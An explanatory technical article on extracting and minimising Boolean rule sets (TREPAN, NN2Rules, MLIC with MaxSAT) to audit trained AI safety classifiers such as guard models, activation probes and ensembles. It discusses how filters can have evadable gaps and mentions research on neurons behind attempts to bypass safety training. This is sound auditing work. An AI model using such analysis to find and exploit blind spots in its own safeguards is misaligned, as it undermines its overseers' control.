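# Boolean Rule Extraction and MaxSAT Simplification for Auditing Learned Safety Classifiers

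## What is a safety classifier, and what would a rule summary of one say?

A safety classifier, or safety filter, is a trained model that blocks or allows the inputs and outputs of an AI system. AI companies put these filters around chatbots and software agents to stop them from helping with weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and similar harms. Developers train the filters on labelled examples instead of writing a policy in code. A filter's decisions therefore depend on its numerical parameters, which can number from hundreds of thousands to many billions, and nobody can work out the policy by reading them.

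Boolean rule extraction is an attempt to describe such a model in a form that people can check. A researcher lists yes-or-no properties of an input, such as "asks for instructions", and records which of them hold for each of many inputs, along with the decision of the filter under study, called the source classifier. The researcher then searches for a short set of if-then rules that gives the same decisions. A MaxSAT solver, a program for a type of logical optimisation problem, can look for the shortest such set. An auditor could then use the rules to compare the filter's behaviour with the operator's policy. This comparison is useful only if the rules describe the filter correctly, and they can be wrong in more than one way.

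### Kinds of safety classifier

Many filters compare a risk score with a threshold. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) writes the score for a text y as S(y) and the threshold as τ. The filter lets the text through if S(y) ≤ τ and withholds it otherwise. Lowering τ stops more harmful text and also more harmless text. Anyone with access to the settings can look up the threshold, but the score needs explaining. In 2026, it comes from three main kinds of model.

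Guard models are separate language models that read a prompt or a response and return a verdict. One example is ExpGuard, which Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built for finance, medicine and law. General-purpose guard models can miss harm that depends on jargon. A request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations looks harmless unless the reader knows that a haircut is a risk-based reduction in an asset's value. To label the training data, the team had three language models from different developers pick a harm category for each example, and kept only the examples on which at least two agreed. ExpGuard learned from these filtered votes, so no written rule determines a given verdict.

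Some guard models also produce explanations in prose. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small decoder to a guard model that an auditor can call on for a short written rationale. A language-model judge rated up to 87.73% of these rationales acceptable. However, each rationale concerns one decision and gives an auditor little basis for predicting the next, whereas a rule set is meant to cover the filter's behaviour as a whole.

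Probes work on the protected model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probing began as a way to find out what information a frozen model's internal states contain, and researchers later adapted it for safety monitoring. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, a recent example from the company Reflection AI. It updates a harm score at every token (a word or piece of a word), using the earlier conversation as context. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages in the test set, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. On isolated requests, the text monitors did better than the probe at low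 false-alarm rates.

A language model produced the probe's training labels by working through a fixed graph of questions about cyber policy. The graph is a readable decision procedure, and an auditor who studied it would learn what the probe was supposed to imitate. The probe itself consists of about 350,000 fitted parameters, and what it does may differ from what the graph prescribes.

Ensembles combine several scores. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the formula for a system that Anthropic designed to guard its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe monitors every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes on to a text classifier, and the final score is

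z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

The reason to combine the probe and the text classifier is that their errors are more independent than those of two text classifiers. Under the formula, a high score from one can offset a low score from the other, so a summary of the system can't attribute a block to either one alone. The order of the stages also matters, because if the probe's score stays low, the text classifier never runs on the exchange.

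In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, while the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Only about one in a hundred escalated exchanges would have been blocked. Even a perfect description of the probe would therefore describe the system poorly, so an auditor has to decide at the start which one is the source classifier.

Large deployments combine all of these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that can pause an answer midway, topical classifiers that identify conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a "safety reasoner", a guard model that places each response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks high-risk responses. Shortly before that model's release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no apparent connection to cybersecurity.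 An auditor would want to know what kinds of legitimate work are interrupted, and a good rule set could describe them more generally than a list of incidents could.

### A running example

Real filters are too large to work through by hand, so a small invented one will serve. Four predicates, or yes-or-no properties, describe each input:

- w: the input names a weapon
- i: it asks for instructions
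- f: it has a fictional frame
- n: it has a news or history context

The auditor has a sample of 300 inputs and the filter's decision on each.

| | Neither f nor n | f only | n only | Both f and n | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w and i | 40 blocked | 30 blocked | 28 allowed | 2 blocked | 100 |
| w without i | 25 allowed | 25 allowed | 25 allowed | 25 allowed | 100 |
| i without w | 25 allowed | 25 allowed | 25 allowed | 25 allowed | 100 |

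The filter blocks 72 inputs in the sample and allows 228. Every blocked input both names a weapon and asks for instructions. The filter allows an input that does both only if it has a news or history context and no fictional frame. Only two inputs show the effect of the fictional frame. The sample has no inputs that neither name a weapon nor ask for instructions, so it gives no evidence about how the filter treats them.

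### The logical vocabulary

A literal is a predicate or its negation, such as n or NOT n. A term is several literals joined by AND, such as w AND i AND NOT n. Each term works as a rule that predicts "block" if all its literals hold.

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) joins terms with OR. The filter's decisions on the sample fit this one:

(w AND i AND NOT n) OR (w AND i AND f)

A rule set is a DNF formula that predicts "block" when at least one of its terms is true. This form suits auditors because each term is enough on its own to predict "block", so they can read and test each one separately.

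Conjunctive normal form (CNF) turns the arrangement round and joins clauses with AND, where a clause is one literal or several joined by OR. The same decisions in CNF are

w AND i AND (f OR NOT n).

The two formulas agree on all sixteen combinations of the four predicates. CNF is the usual input format for solvers.

SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. To check whether the rules ever block a news item that has no fictional frame, an auditor adds the clauses n and NOT f to the CNF formula and runs a SAT solver. With n true and f false, the clause (f OR NOT n) is false, so no assignment satisfies the formula and the rules never block such an item. The auditor can conclude the same about the filter only if the rules match it.

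MaxSAT adds preferences by dividing clauses into hard and soft. The solver must satisfy every hard clause, and it maximizes the total weight of the soft clauses it satisfies. For example, a problem might have the hard clause (a OR b) and two soft clauses, NOT a with weight 3 and NOT b with weight 1. At least one of a and b must be true, so the solver cannot satisfy both soft clauses. It makes a false and b true, which satisfies the clause with weight 3 and violates the one with weight 1.

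In rule minimisation, each variable represents a choice about the rule set, such as whether the first term contains NOT n. Hard clauses can require the rules to reproduce every recorded decision, and each soft clause can favour leaving out one literal. A solver that runs to completion then returns a rule set that is guaranteed to reproduce those decisions with the fewest literals possible in the permitted form. The guarantee does not cover unrecorded inputs.

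### Fidelity, soundness and completeness

The source classifier blocks input x when c(x) = 1, and the rule set predicts a block when R(x) = 1. A rule summary can provide three things.

- Fidelity is the share of inputs from a stated distribution D on which the rules and the source classifier agree, or P(R(x) = c(x)) for x drawn from D.
- A rule r is sound if the source classifier blocks every input that the rule covers: whenever r(x) = 1, c(x) = 1.
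- A rule set is complete if it covers every input that the source classifier blocks: whenever c(x) = 1, R(x) = 1.

Fidelity is an average over inputs, so it changes with their distribution. Soundness and completeness concern every possible input, and a single counterexample disproves either. Completeness is a property of the whole rule set, but each rule is sound or unsound on its own, so an auditor can rely on a sound rule even if the rest of the set is poor.

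Four candidate summaries of the example filter differ on these measures. An invented block is an input the rules cover but the filter allows, and a hidden block is an input the filter blocks but the rules leave out.

| Rule set | Inputs covered | Invented blocks | Hidden blocks | Fidelity on the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w AND i | 100 | 28 | 0 | 272 of 300 (90.7%) |
| w AND i AND NOT f AND NOT n | 40 | 0 | 32 | 268 of 300 (89.3%) |
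| w AND i AND NOT n | 70 | 0 | 2 | 298 of 300 (99.3%) |
| (w AND i AND NOT n) OR (w AND i AND f) | 72 | 0 | 0 | 300 of 300 (100%) |

An auditor cares about fidelity because it indicates how much of the traffic the summary describes. If the sample resembles real use, w AND i AND NOT n will predict the filter's decision nearly every time, which may be enough for a rough estimate of blocking rates. But w AND i and the four-literal rule below it have opposite faults and almost the same fidelity, so an auditor can't tell from the percentage alone which fault a rule has.

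Soundness matters because an unsound rule covers requests that the filter doesn't block. An auditor who relied on w AND i would conclude that the filter blocks every request for instructions that names a weapon, but 28 such requests in the sample get through because of their news or history context. The auditor might report that the filter obstructs historians, which it mostly does not, or might credit it with a protection that anyone can evade by mentioning the news. I think the second mistake is worse, because people are unlikely to look for a gap that the audit has ruled out.

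Completeness matters because an incomplete rule set leaves some blocks unexplained. The rule w AND i AND NOT n misses the two blocked inputs that combine a fictional frame with a news or history context. A novelist writing about a real event could be blocked this way, and an auditor handling the complaint would find no rule that explains it.

One counterexample among the 300 inputs shows that a rule is unsound or that a rule set is incomplete. Finding none doesn't prove soundness or completeness, because the filter may behave differently on inputs outside the sample. The last rule set in the table is therefore exact on the sample but may not be sound or complete in general.

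All three measures compare the rules with the filter. Kuamr and colleagues define two error rates, one for harmful content that passes and one for safe content that is blocked, which compare the filter's decisions with whether the content is actually harmful. A perfect summary of a bad filter is still useful to an auditor because it describes the filter's mistakes accurately.

### What researchers have tested on safety filters

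Researchers have tested few rule-learning methods on safety filters. The closest work, *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues at IBM, 2025), extracted rules from two guard models, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard. The rules' fidelity ranged from 98% for Granite Guardian on the HarmBench dataset to 57% for Llama Guard on an OpenAI moderation dataset. The team condensed the rules by clustering similar concepts and having a language model name each cluster, rather than using MaxSAT. *J-Miner* (2026) recovers compact rules from fine-tuned language-model classifiers, while *ConceptGuard* (2025) and *GateWatch* (2026) build the filter itself out of logical rules.

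As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply MaxSAT minimisation to a safety filter, so any expectation of how well it would work there is inferred from rule learning on other kinds of data.

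## How are rules extracted from a trained classifier?

Since the late 1980s, researchers have extracted rules from trained neural networks in two main ways. Pedagogical methods treat the classifier as a black box. They run it on many inputs and fit rules to its decisions. Decompositional methods use the classifier's parameters to translate individual units or layers into rules, then combine these into rules about the input. An auditor who can only send text to a filter and see what it blocks has to use a pedagogical method. An auditor who also has the weights can use either kind, or a method that combines them.

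### Fitting rules to the classifier's decisions

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, introduced TREPAN in the mid-1990s. TREPAN is a pedagogical method that researchers still use as a baseline. It builds a decision tree in which each internal node tests the input and each leaf gives a decision. Every path from the top of the tree to a "block" leaf is a rule.

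Ordinary tree learners divide the training examples at every test, so they have very little data for choosing the tests near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN can add to this data by generating more inputs and running the network to label them.

1. Replace the labels in the training data with the network's own decisions, and start with a tree that is a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is measured on those inputs.
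3. Collect the training examples that arrive there and add generated inputs until there are enough to choose a test. The experiments used at least 1,000.
4. Find the single condition that best separates the network's decisions, then try to extend it to an m-of-n test, which is true when at least m of its n conditions hold.
5. On each new branch, generate more inputs to see whether the decisions there are nearly uniform. If the algorithm is 95% confident that at least 95% of them agree, the branch stays a leaf.
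6. Return to step 2 until no leaf needs splitting or the tree reaches its size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

TREPAN generates an input by separately drawing a value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data. The input must satisfy every test on the path to the current leaf.

Suppose the invented filter depends only on the predicates w, i, f and n. In the auditor's sample of 300 inputs, 132 have a fictional frame and 130 have a news or history context, but only two of the 100 inputs that name a weapon and ask for instructions have both. Because TREPAN draws the two properties independently, about 19% of the inputs it generated for that branch would have both. It would add 900 generated inputs to the branch's 100 to reach 1,000, so the auditor could see how the filter treats the combination in about 170 more cases. At the top of the tree, about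 one generated input in nine would neither name a weapon nor ask for instructions, a case missing from the sample. Two tests could then describe the filter: 2-of-{w, i} and, where that holds, 1-of-{f, NOT n}.

Independent draws also produce combinations that never occur in ordinary use, and the network's decisions on them may be arbitrary. For a safety filter, these combinations are partly an advantage, because people trying to evade it look for unusual inputs. A more practical difficulty is that a real filter reads text, so someone has to write a text to fit each combination of predicates.

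The test in step 5 tolerates exceptions, so a rule from a TREPAN leaf may not be sound. Step 2 favours common inputs. For example, a leaf that 30% of inputs reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it before a leaf that 4% reach, with 50% fidelity, which scores 0.02. If the tree reaches its size limit before expanding the rarer leaf, a rare kind of block may never get an accurate description.

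Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets, using networks with at most one hidden layer of 40 units. Fidelity on held-out examples ranged from 85.7%, on a set of DNA sequences, to 95.9%, on congressional voting records. On a larger DNA task, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 tests, while trees that the standard C4.5 algorithm learned directly from the data averaged 155 and were slightly less accurate.

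### Translating neurons into rules

A decompositional method begins with a single neuron. If the inputs are yes-or-no properties, the neuron adds up the weights of those that are true and compares the total with a threshold. The invented filter could be one such neuron, which blocks when

3w + 3i + f − n > 5.5,

with 1 for true and 0 for false. KT, one of the earliest extraction algorithms, separates inputs with positive weights from those with negative weights, as Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*. It looks for combinations of positive inputs that push the total over the threshold, then checks which negative inputs have to be false. Here the search goes like this:

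- With w, i and f true, the total is 7. If n is also true it falls to 6, which is still enough, so n makes no difference. The rule is w AND i AND f.
- With only w and i true, the total is 6. If n is also true it falls to 5, which is too low. The rule is w AND i AND NOT n.
- Without w or without i, the total is never more than 4, so there are no other rules.

These are the two terms of the filter's DNF formula. Each is sound, and together they are complete for this neuron, because the search covered every combination. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so exhaustive search is feasible only for small networks.

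In a network with several layers, KT writes rules for each neuron in terms of the layer before it and substitutes backwards until only the inputs remain. This works if every hidden neuron is either on or off, which was nearly true of older networks because their neurons tended towards one of two values. Many later networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their weighted sum is negative and the sum itself when it is positive. A rule that records only whether a ReLU is active omits the size of its output, which the next layer depends on.

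*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) avoids the problem by attaching a function to each rule. A ReLU network's inputs can be divided into regions within which each neuron's output is a linear function of the input. NN2Rules describes each region with a rule and stores the function that applies there.

Their example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. A tomato is red or yellow, and small, medium or big. The network has two hidden neurons:

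h₁ = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

h₂ = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

The answer is "ripe" if h₁ + h₂ − 1 ≥ 0. Extraction takes three steps.

1. Simplify the first layer. Every tomato has exactly one colour and one size, so h₁ becomes ReLU(3·red + medium + big − 3) and h₂ becomes ReLU(red + medium + big − 1). For red tomatoes, both equal medium + big. For yellow ones, both are zero.
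2. Combine the neurons within each region. The final sum is 2·(medium + big) − 1 for red tomatoes and −1 for yellow ones.
3. Find where the sum is at least zero. This gives two rules for "ripe": red AND medium, and red AND big.

In larger networks, NN2Rules finds the regions by fixing one feature at a time, always in the same order, until the fixed values determine whether the neuron is active. The fixed order makes it fast to combine rules from different neurons, because two rules are compatible only if one is the beginning of the other. However, it also splits broad rules into many narrow ones.

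Lal and Mithal applied the method to four public datasets, using networks with six neurons in the first hidden layer and three in the second. The rules agreed with the network on every test input, as the construction guarantees, but the method produced 182 rules for a dataset on cars and 12,802 for one on incomes. When they kept only rules that covered at least one training example, the income list shrank to 553 rules and its fidelity to the network fell to 99.2%.

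However, the shortened lists could agree with the network much less often on inputs that the network itself got wrong. On the car data, the shortened list agreed with the network on 94.5% of all test inputs but only 53.8% of the network's errors. A simplified TREPAN, which fitted a tree to the training data without generating inputs, reached 95.1% and 38.5%. The full TREPAN might have done better, since generating inputs is its main advantage. Rules that depend on training data can be least reliable on the errors an auditor wants to explain, such as a filter blocking legitimate requests.

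### Rules from a security filter

In *Exact and Approximate Rule Extraction from Neural Networks with Boolean Features*, Mereani and Howe extracted rules from neural networks that detect cross-site scripting, an attack that gets a website to run malicious code in other users' browsers. This was an early case of rule extraction from a security filter. Each network had ten hidden units and read only yes-or-no features of a script, such as whether it contains the word "alert".

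A classifier of this kind is a Boolean function, so it has a finite truth table. Mereani and Howe ran one of the networks, which used 16 features, on all 65,536 possible feature combinations. The network labelled 41,549 malicious and 23,987 benign, and a standard minimisation procedure merged the benign rows into 2,560 rules. A script that matches none of these rules counts as malicious. The rules reproduce the network exactly, although the method extracts them without using its weights. A pedagogical method can thus be exact if the input space is small enough to enumerate.

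The main network used 34 features, which have about 17 billion combinations, so Mereani and Howe had to sample. They built a truth table for only the most informative features. For each row, they took 1,024 training scripts, overwrote those features with the row's values, ran the network on the results and recorded the majority decision. In early trials they had filled in the other features at random, which worked poorly because the generated inputs didn't resemble real scripts.

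| Features in the table | Rules after minimisation | Accuracy on test scripts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 91.96% |
| 4 | 3 | 98.95% |
| 8 | 29 | 98.13% |
| 12 | 229 | 99.82% |
| 16 | 2,488 | 99.90% |

The network's accuracy was 99.88%. These percentages measure agreement with the true labels, not fidelity to the network, but they limit how often the rules and the network can disagree. On 24,096 test scripts, the 16-feature rules made 24 errors and the network made 27. The two can therefore disagree on at most 51 scripts, so fidelity on the test set is above 99.7%. The rules could still reproduce none of the network's 27 errors.

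The 16-feature table took more than five days to compute. In a follow-up, *Rule Extraction from Neural Networks and Other Classifiers Applied to XSS Detection*, Mereani and Howe (2021) cut this to about three hours by starting with 32 samples per row and taking more only when the vote was close. Accuracy was 99.87%. Close votes came mostly from rows that matched few or no test scripts, so they had little effect on accuracy, but an attacker could still write a script that matches one of those rows.

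Mereani and Howe note that anyone can look up the rule behind a given decision, but they doubt that a person could understand thousands of rules as a whole. With 12 features, cutting the number of rules to a tenth lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### An early attempt on prose

Detectors of malicious scripts can work from a fixed list of symbols and keywords. Prose has a far larger vocabulary, and early work on it extracted individual words and phrases. For example, in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, Murdoch and Szlam (2017) distilled text models into lists of phrases. In *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) looked for if-then rules that combine words.

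Their source classifier sorted newsgroup posts into medicine, space, cryptography and electronics. It used 30,346 word features and had two hidden layers of 100 units. For each post, the researchers calculated whether a small increase in each word's value would raise or lower the network's score for its chosen class. They reduced the result to 1, −1 or 0, kept the 1,000 most informative words and fitted rules with RIPPER, an algorithm that adds conditions one at a time and then prunes them. One rule, which assigned posts to electronics if "circuit" had the value 1, matched the network on all 32 posts it covered.

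Averaged over the four classes, the rules had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.69. When a rule applied, it nearly always matched the network's answer, but the rules missed about three in ten of the posts that the network put in a class. An auditor who used rules like these to predict what a filter blocks would rarely predict a block that the filter didn't make, but would miss many of the blocks it did make.

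The rules also depended on RIPPER's settings. Among the rule sets that scored within 1% of the best one, on average 50% to 79% of the rules exactly matched those in the best set, depending on the class, although the sets classified 94% to 97% of posts identically. Several different explanations thus fitted the network about equally well. The conditions are also less transparent than they look, because whether "circuit" counts as 1 depends on the network's response to the post, so nobody can apply the rule without running the network.

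### Newer methods

Two newer methods produce much shorter rule sets for networks that take tabular data as input. CGXplain, by Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023), replaces the greedy search of a tree learner with column generation. Column generation solves a linear program over a small pool of candidate rules, uses the solution to look for a new rule that would improve it, and repeats. The objective penalises long rule sets as well as errors. Repeated runs on the same network gave identical rules, which removes one source of the variation that Sushil and colleagues found.

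CGXplain has a pedagogical version and a decompositional version, so comparing them directly tests how much access to a network's hidden layers helps. The pedagogical version fits rules to the network's outputs. The decompositional version starts from those rules, uses the hidden layers to predict where those rules disagree with the network, and translates the result into extra rules about the inputs. It keeps an extra rule only if fidelity improves. Across five datasets, it reached an average fidelity of 89.6% to 94.7% with about four to seven rules. On telescope data, it reached 91.5% with about seven rules, while an earlier decompositional method, ECLAIRE, needed 392 rules to reach 87.4%. Using the hidden layers improved fidelity by only 0 to 1.3 percentage points over the pedagogical version, with the largest gain on the task that was hardest for the network.

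Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, in *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), fit a decision tree to a trained network's decisions, turn its paths into rules, discard rules that contribute little and build the rest into a new network whose layers compute AND, OR and numerical comparisons. Converting the tree into rules is exact, but the tree only approximates the original network. On a breast cancer dataset, the original network was 94% accurate and the 14 extracted rules were 89% accurate. Removing three rules that lowered accuracy raised it to 92%, and a final set of four rules kept it there. On a diabetes dataset, the team reduced 31 rules to eight, which were 73% accurate compared with the original network's 77%. The new network is guaranteed to follow its rules, but an auditor who wants to understand the original network has no such guarantee.

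NeuroLogic, a three-phase method by Geng and colleagues, works on much larger networks by first writing rules about hidden neurons and then relating them to the input.

1. Distilling: for each class, find neurons in a chosen layer that are active for nearly all of that class's inputs and that no other class shares.
2. Decoding: find the neurons in the preceding layer that contribute most to these, and give each a threshold. "This neuron is above its threshold" then serves as a predicate. Each combination of predicates that occurs among the class's inputs becomes a term in a DNF formula.
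3. Grounding: work out what each predicate means in terms of the input.

For a handwritten-digit classifier with four layers of 256 neurons, the rules over hidden neurons had about 1,600 terms per class and were 89.38% accurate on test images, compared with 97.64% for the network. Also expressing the predicates in terms of pixels, to make the rules readable, lowered accuracy to 83.44%.

For ResNet-50, a large image classifier, NeuroLogic used only the final layer. The rules were 71.27% accurate, compared with 76.13% for the network. To ground the predicates, the researchers masked parts of images to see which parts each neuron depended on, then named those parts by eye. One of the resulting rules, nose AND ears AND legs for the English springer spaniel, covered all 892 sample images of the breed. That count does not measure the rule's soundness because it leaves out images of other classes,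 and the rule, taken literally, would cover almost any dog.

MechaRule has handled the largest models, with up to 7 billion parameters, but its rules serve a different purpose. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) look for neurons that control a behaviour, such as getting a sum right. They first fit rules to the model's successes and failures, using predicates that a language model proposed, such as "first operand divisible by 3". They then use these rules to divide the inputs into groups for later experiments.

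The next step is to ablate neurons, which means replacing their activity with a baseline such as its average. Testing each neuron separately would be slow, so MechaRule ablates large groups. It drops groups with little effect and splits the others until it reaches single neurons. In validation runs, this found 97.0% of the most influential neurons with about 2% of the work of testing each one. The search can miss a neuron whose effect disappears when others in its group are ablated too.

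For each influential neuron, MechaRule then learns a rule that predicts which inputs will get a different result if that neuron is ablated. In experiments on arithmetic and on attempts to bypass the models' safety training, it found 1,749 influential neurons, but only 399 had rules that predicted the effect well on new inputs, with a correlation of at least 0.70. Ablating all the neurons it found for a model's arithmetic turned at least 97.6% of correct answers into wrong ones. This is strong evidence that the neurons matter, which a surrogate fitted to inputs and outputs cannot provide. But each rule predicts when one neuron makes a difference, so together the rules do not summarize what the model decides.

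### Access, size and exactness

| Method | Access required | Largest case reported | Match to the source classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | Decisions on generated inputs | One hidden layer of 40 units | Approximate |
| Full truth table | Decisions on every combination | 16 yes-or-no features | Exact |
| Sampled truth table | Decisions on altered training examples | 34 yes-or-no features | Approximate |
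| NN2Rules | All weights | Nine hidden neurons | Exact |
| CGXplain | Decisions, and hidden activity in one version | About 1,000 input features | Approximate |
| NeuroLogic | Weights and hidden activity | ResNet-50, final layer only | Approximate |
| MechaRule | Ability to overwrite hidden activity | Language models of 7 billion parameters | Approximate, one neuron at a time |

Both exact methods rely on inputs with a limited number of distinct values, and both have handled only very small networks. Even a small safety filter like Reflection AI's probe is far larger and takes continuous activations as input instead of yes-or-no features. Auditors of current filters should therefore expect approximate rules, whichever method they use.

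For most audits, a pedagogical method looks like the better starting point because it does not need the operator's weights and can treat a whole system as the source classifier. In a system like Anthropic's, where a probe decides whether a second classifier runs, a decompositional method would have to translate both models and the threshold between them. CGXplain's results suggest that an auditor may lose little fidelity by ignoring the model's internals, although they come from small tabular tasks and may not carry over to text.

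The pedagogical approach also allows a choice of algorithm for fitting the rules. TREPAN chooses its tests greedily, so it can miss a shorter description that fits equally well. A MaxSAT solver can instead search for the smallest rule set of a given form that fits the same labelled inputs.

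## How does MaxSAT find a small rule set that matches a classifier's decisions?

Malioutov and Meel (2018), in *MLIC*, worked out how to express rule learning as a problem for an ordinary MaxSAT solver, which can choose all of a formula's literals together. Their method, MLIC, looks for the formula with the lowest value of

number of literals + λ × number of errors,

where an error is a training example that the formula gets wrong. The user sets λ (lambda), which is the price of one error measured in literals. At λ = 2, one extra literal is worth adding if it corrects a single error, but three extra literals are not.

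### The encoding

MLIC learns a formula in CNF, an AND of ORs, and the user fixes the number of clauses, k, in advance. This section calls the clauses of the learned formula "rule clauses" to distinguish them from the clauses of the MaxSAT problem.

Each training example records which predicates hold and has a label, 1 or 0. MLIC treats the negation of each predicate as a further option, which gives m literals to choose from. Two kinds of variable describe a possible solution:

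- b(c, ℓ) is true if rule clause c contains the literal ℓ. There are k × m of these.
- e(x) is true if the formula may get example x wrong. There is one for each example.

The soft clauses express the objective. Each b(c, ℓ) has a soft clause NOT b(c, ℓ) with weight 1, so each literal in the formula adds 1 to the total penalty. Each e(x) has a soft clause NOT e(x) with weight λ, so each error adds λ.

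The hard clauses tie these variables to the labels. If e(x) is false, the formula has to give x the right label.

- If the label is 1, every rule clause must contain at least one literal that is true of x. MLIC writes one hard clause for each rule clause c: e(x) OR b(c, ℓ₁) OR b(c, ℓ₂) OR …, where ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on are the literals true of x.
- If the label is 0, at least one rule clause must contain none of those literals. A helper variable z(x, c) stands for "rule clause c contains no literal that is true of x". The hard clause e(x) OR z(x, 1) OR … OR z(x, k) requires at least one helper to be true unless x is an error. Further hard clauses of the form NOT z(x, c) OR NOT b(c, ℓ), one for each literal true of x, give the helper its meaning.

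The solver returns a value for every variable, and the b variables that are true spell out the formula.

MLIC can also produce a DNF rule set without a new encoding, because the negation of a CNF formula is a DNF formula. The auditor swaps the labels so that "allow" is 1 and "block" is 0, learns a CNF formula for "allow", and negates it to get a DNF formula for "block". Negation turns each rule clause into a term with the same number of literals and doesn't change the number of errors.

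For the invented weapons filter, the CNF formula for "allow" is

(NOT w OR NOT i OR n) AND (NOT w OR NOT i OR NOT f),

and its negation is the rule set (w AND i AND NOT n) OR (w AND i AND f).

Two inputs from the auditor's sample illustrate the hard clauses. Input x names a weapon, asks for instructions and has a news context but no fictional frame, and the filter allows it. The literals true of x are w, i, NOT f and n, so each of the two rule clauses must contain at least one of them. The first contains n and the second contains NOT f. Input y is the same except that it also has a fictional frame, and the filter blocks it. The literals true of y are w, i, f and n, so at least one rule clause must contain none of them. The second clause contains none.

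The whole problem has 16 b variables, 300 e variables and 144 helper variables, with 316 soft clauses and 1,104 hard ones. An auditor could shrink it by merging inputs with the same predicate values and decision into one example with a larger weight. Only 12 combinations occur in the sample, so merging would reduce the total from 1,420 clauses to 73 without changing the answer.

A simple way to solve a MaxSAT problem is to find any solution, then use a SAT solver to search for a better one, repeating until the solver proves that none exists. The last solution found is then optimal. If time runs out earlier, the user may still get a good rule set, but without proof that it is the best one.

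### Choosing λ

An empty rule clause is always false, so MLIC can't drop a clause by leaving it empty. To find the best rule set with at most two terms, the auditor therefore runs the solver with k = 1 and again with k = 2, then keeps the result with the lower total penalty. The auditor can calculate the penalty for having no rules by hand.

| Rule set | Literals | Errors | Cost | Cheapest when |
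|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules (never predict "block") | 0 | 72 | 72λ | λ is below about 0.043 |
| w AND i | 2 | 28 | 2 + 28λ | Never |
| w AND i AND NOT n | 3 | 2 | 3 + 2λ | λ is between about 0.043 and 1.5 |
| (w AND i AND NOT n) OR (w AND i AND f) | 6 | 0 | 6 | λ is above 1.5 |

The second term adds three literals and corrects two errors, so the optimal rule set includes it when the penalty for an error is more than 1.5 times the penalty for a literal. Below that threshold, the optimal rule set omits this term, which covers novelists writing about a real event, even though the classifier blocked two such cases in the sample.

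Malioutov and Meel proved that raising λ never makes the optimal formula shorter and never gives it more errors. Let A minimize the number of literals plus λ times the number of errors at a lower λ, and let B minimize the same sum at a higher λ. A's sum is no greater than B's at the lower λ, and B's is no greater than A's at the higher λ. Adding these two inequalities shows that B has no more errors than A. The first inequality then implies that A has no more literals than B. An auditor can therefore raise λ step by step and see which kinds of block each additional literal explains.

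The effect of a given λ depends on the sample size. With ten times as many inputs in the same proportions, the second term would correct 20 errors, and the threshold would fall from 1.5 to 0.15. Some methods adjust for sample size. In *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) typically set the penalty for each literal at a fixed share of the number of examples. At 0.5%, one of the shares they tested, the total penalty for the second term's literals would outweigh the errors it corrects at any sample size, because the blocks it explains make up only 0.67% of inputs.

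Rare blocks can also lead MaxSAT to choose few or no rules. In Anthropic's trial on live traffic, the full system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about five blocks. At λ = 1, an empty rule set would have a penalty of about 5, and any rule set with more than five literals would have a higher one. An auditor would need to oversample blocked inputs or set a much higher penalty for missing them.

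MLIC also allows separate weights for the two kinds of error. A high weight on invented blocks favours sound rules, and a high weight on hidden blocks favours a complete rule set. To force every rule to be sound on the sample, an auditor can make NOT e(x) a hard clause for every allowed input. Literals can also have different weights. Ghosh, Malioutov and Meel (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Interpretable Classification Rules*, point out that hard clauses can ban or require a predicate. An auditor could use this to exclude predicates that people find hard to judge.

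### From learning rules to extracting them

Rule learning becomes rule extraction when the labels are the source classifier's decisions, as in TREPAN. The encoding is otherwise unchanged, but an error is now a disagreement between the rules and the classifier, so fewer errors mean higher fidelity on the sample. Ghosh and colleagues suggest using their learner this way to explain black-box classifiers, but their experiments, like those of Malioutov and Meel, used ordinary labelled data.

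In ordinary data, some labels are wrong, so a short formula that ignores a few odd examples may predict new ones better. In extraction, the labels are the filter's recorded decisions, so a rule set that ignores one leaves out something the filter did. This is a reason to use a higher λ for extraction than for learning. Even with a high λ, if the filter blocks one text and allows another with the same predicate values, every rule set gets at least one of them wrong.

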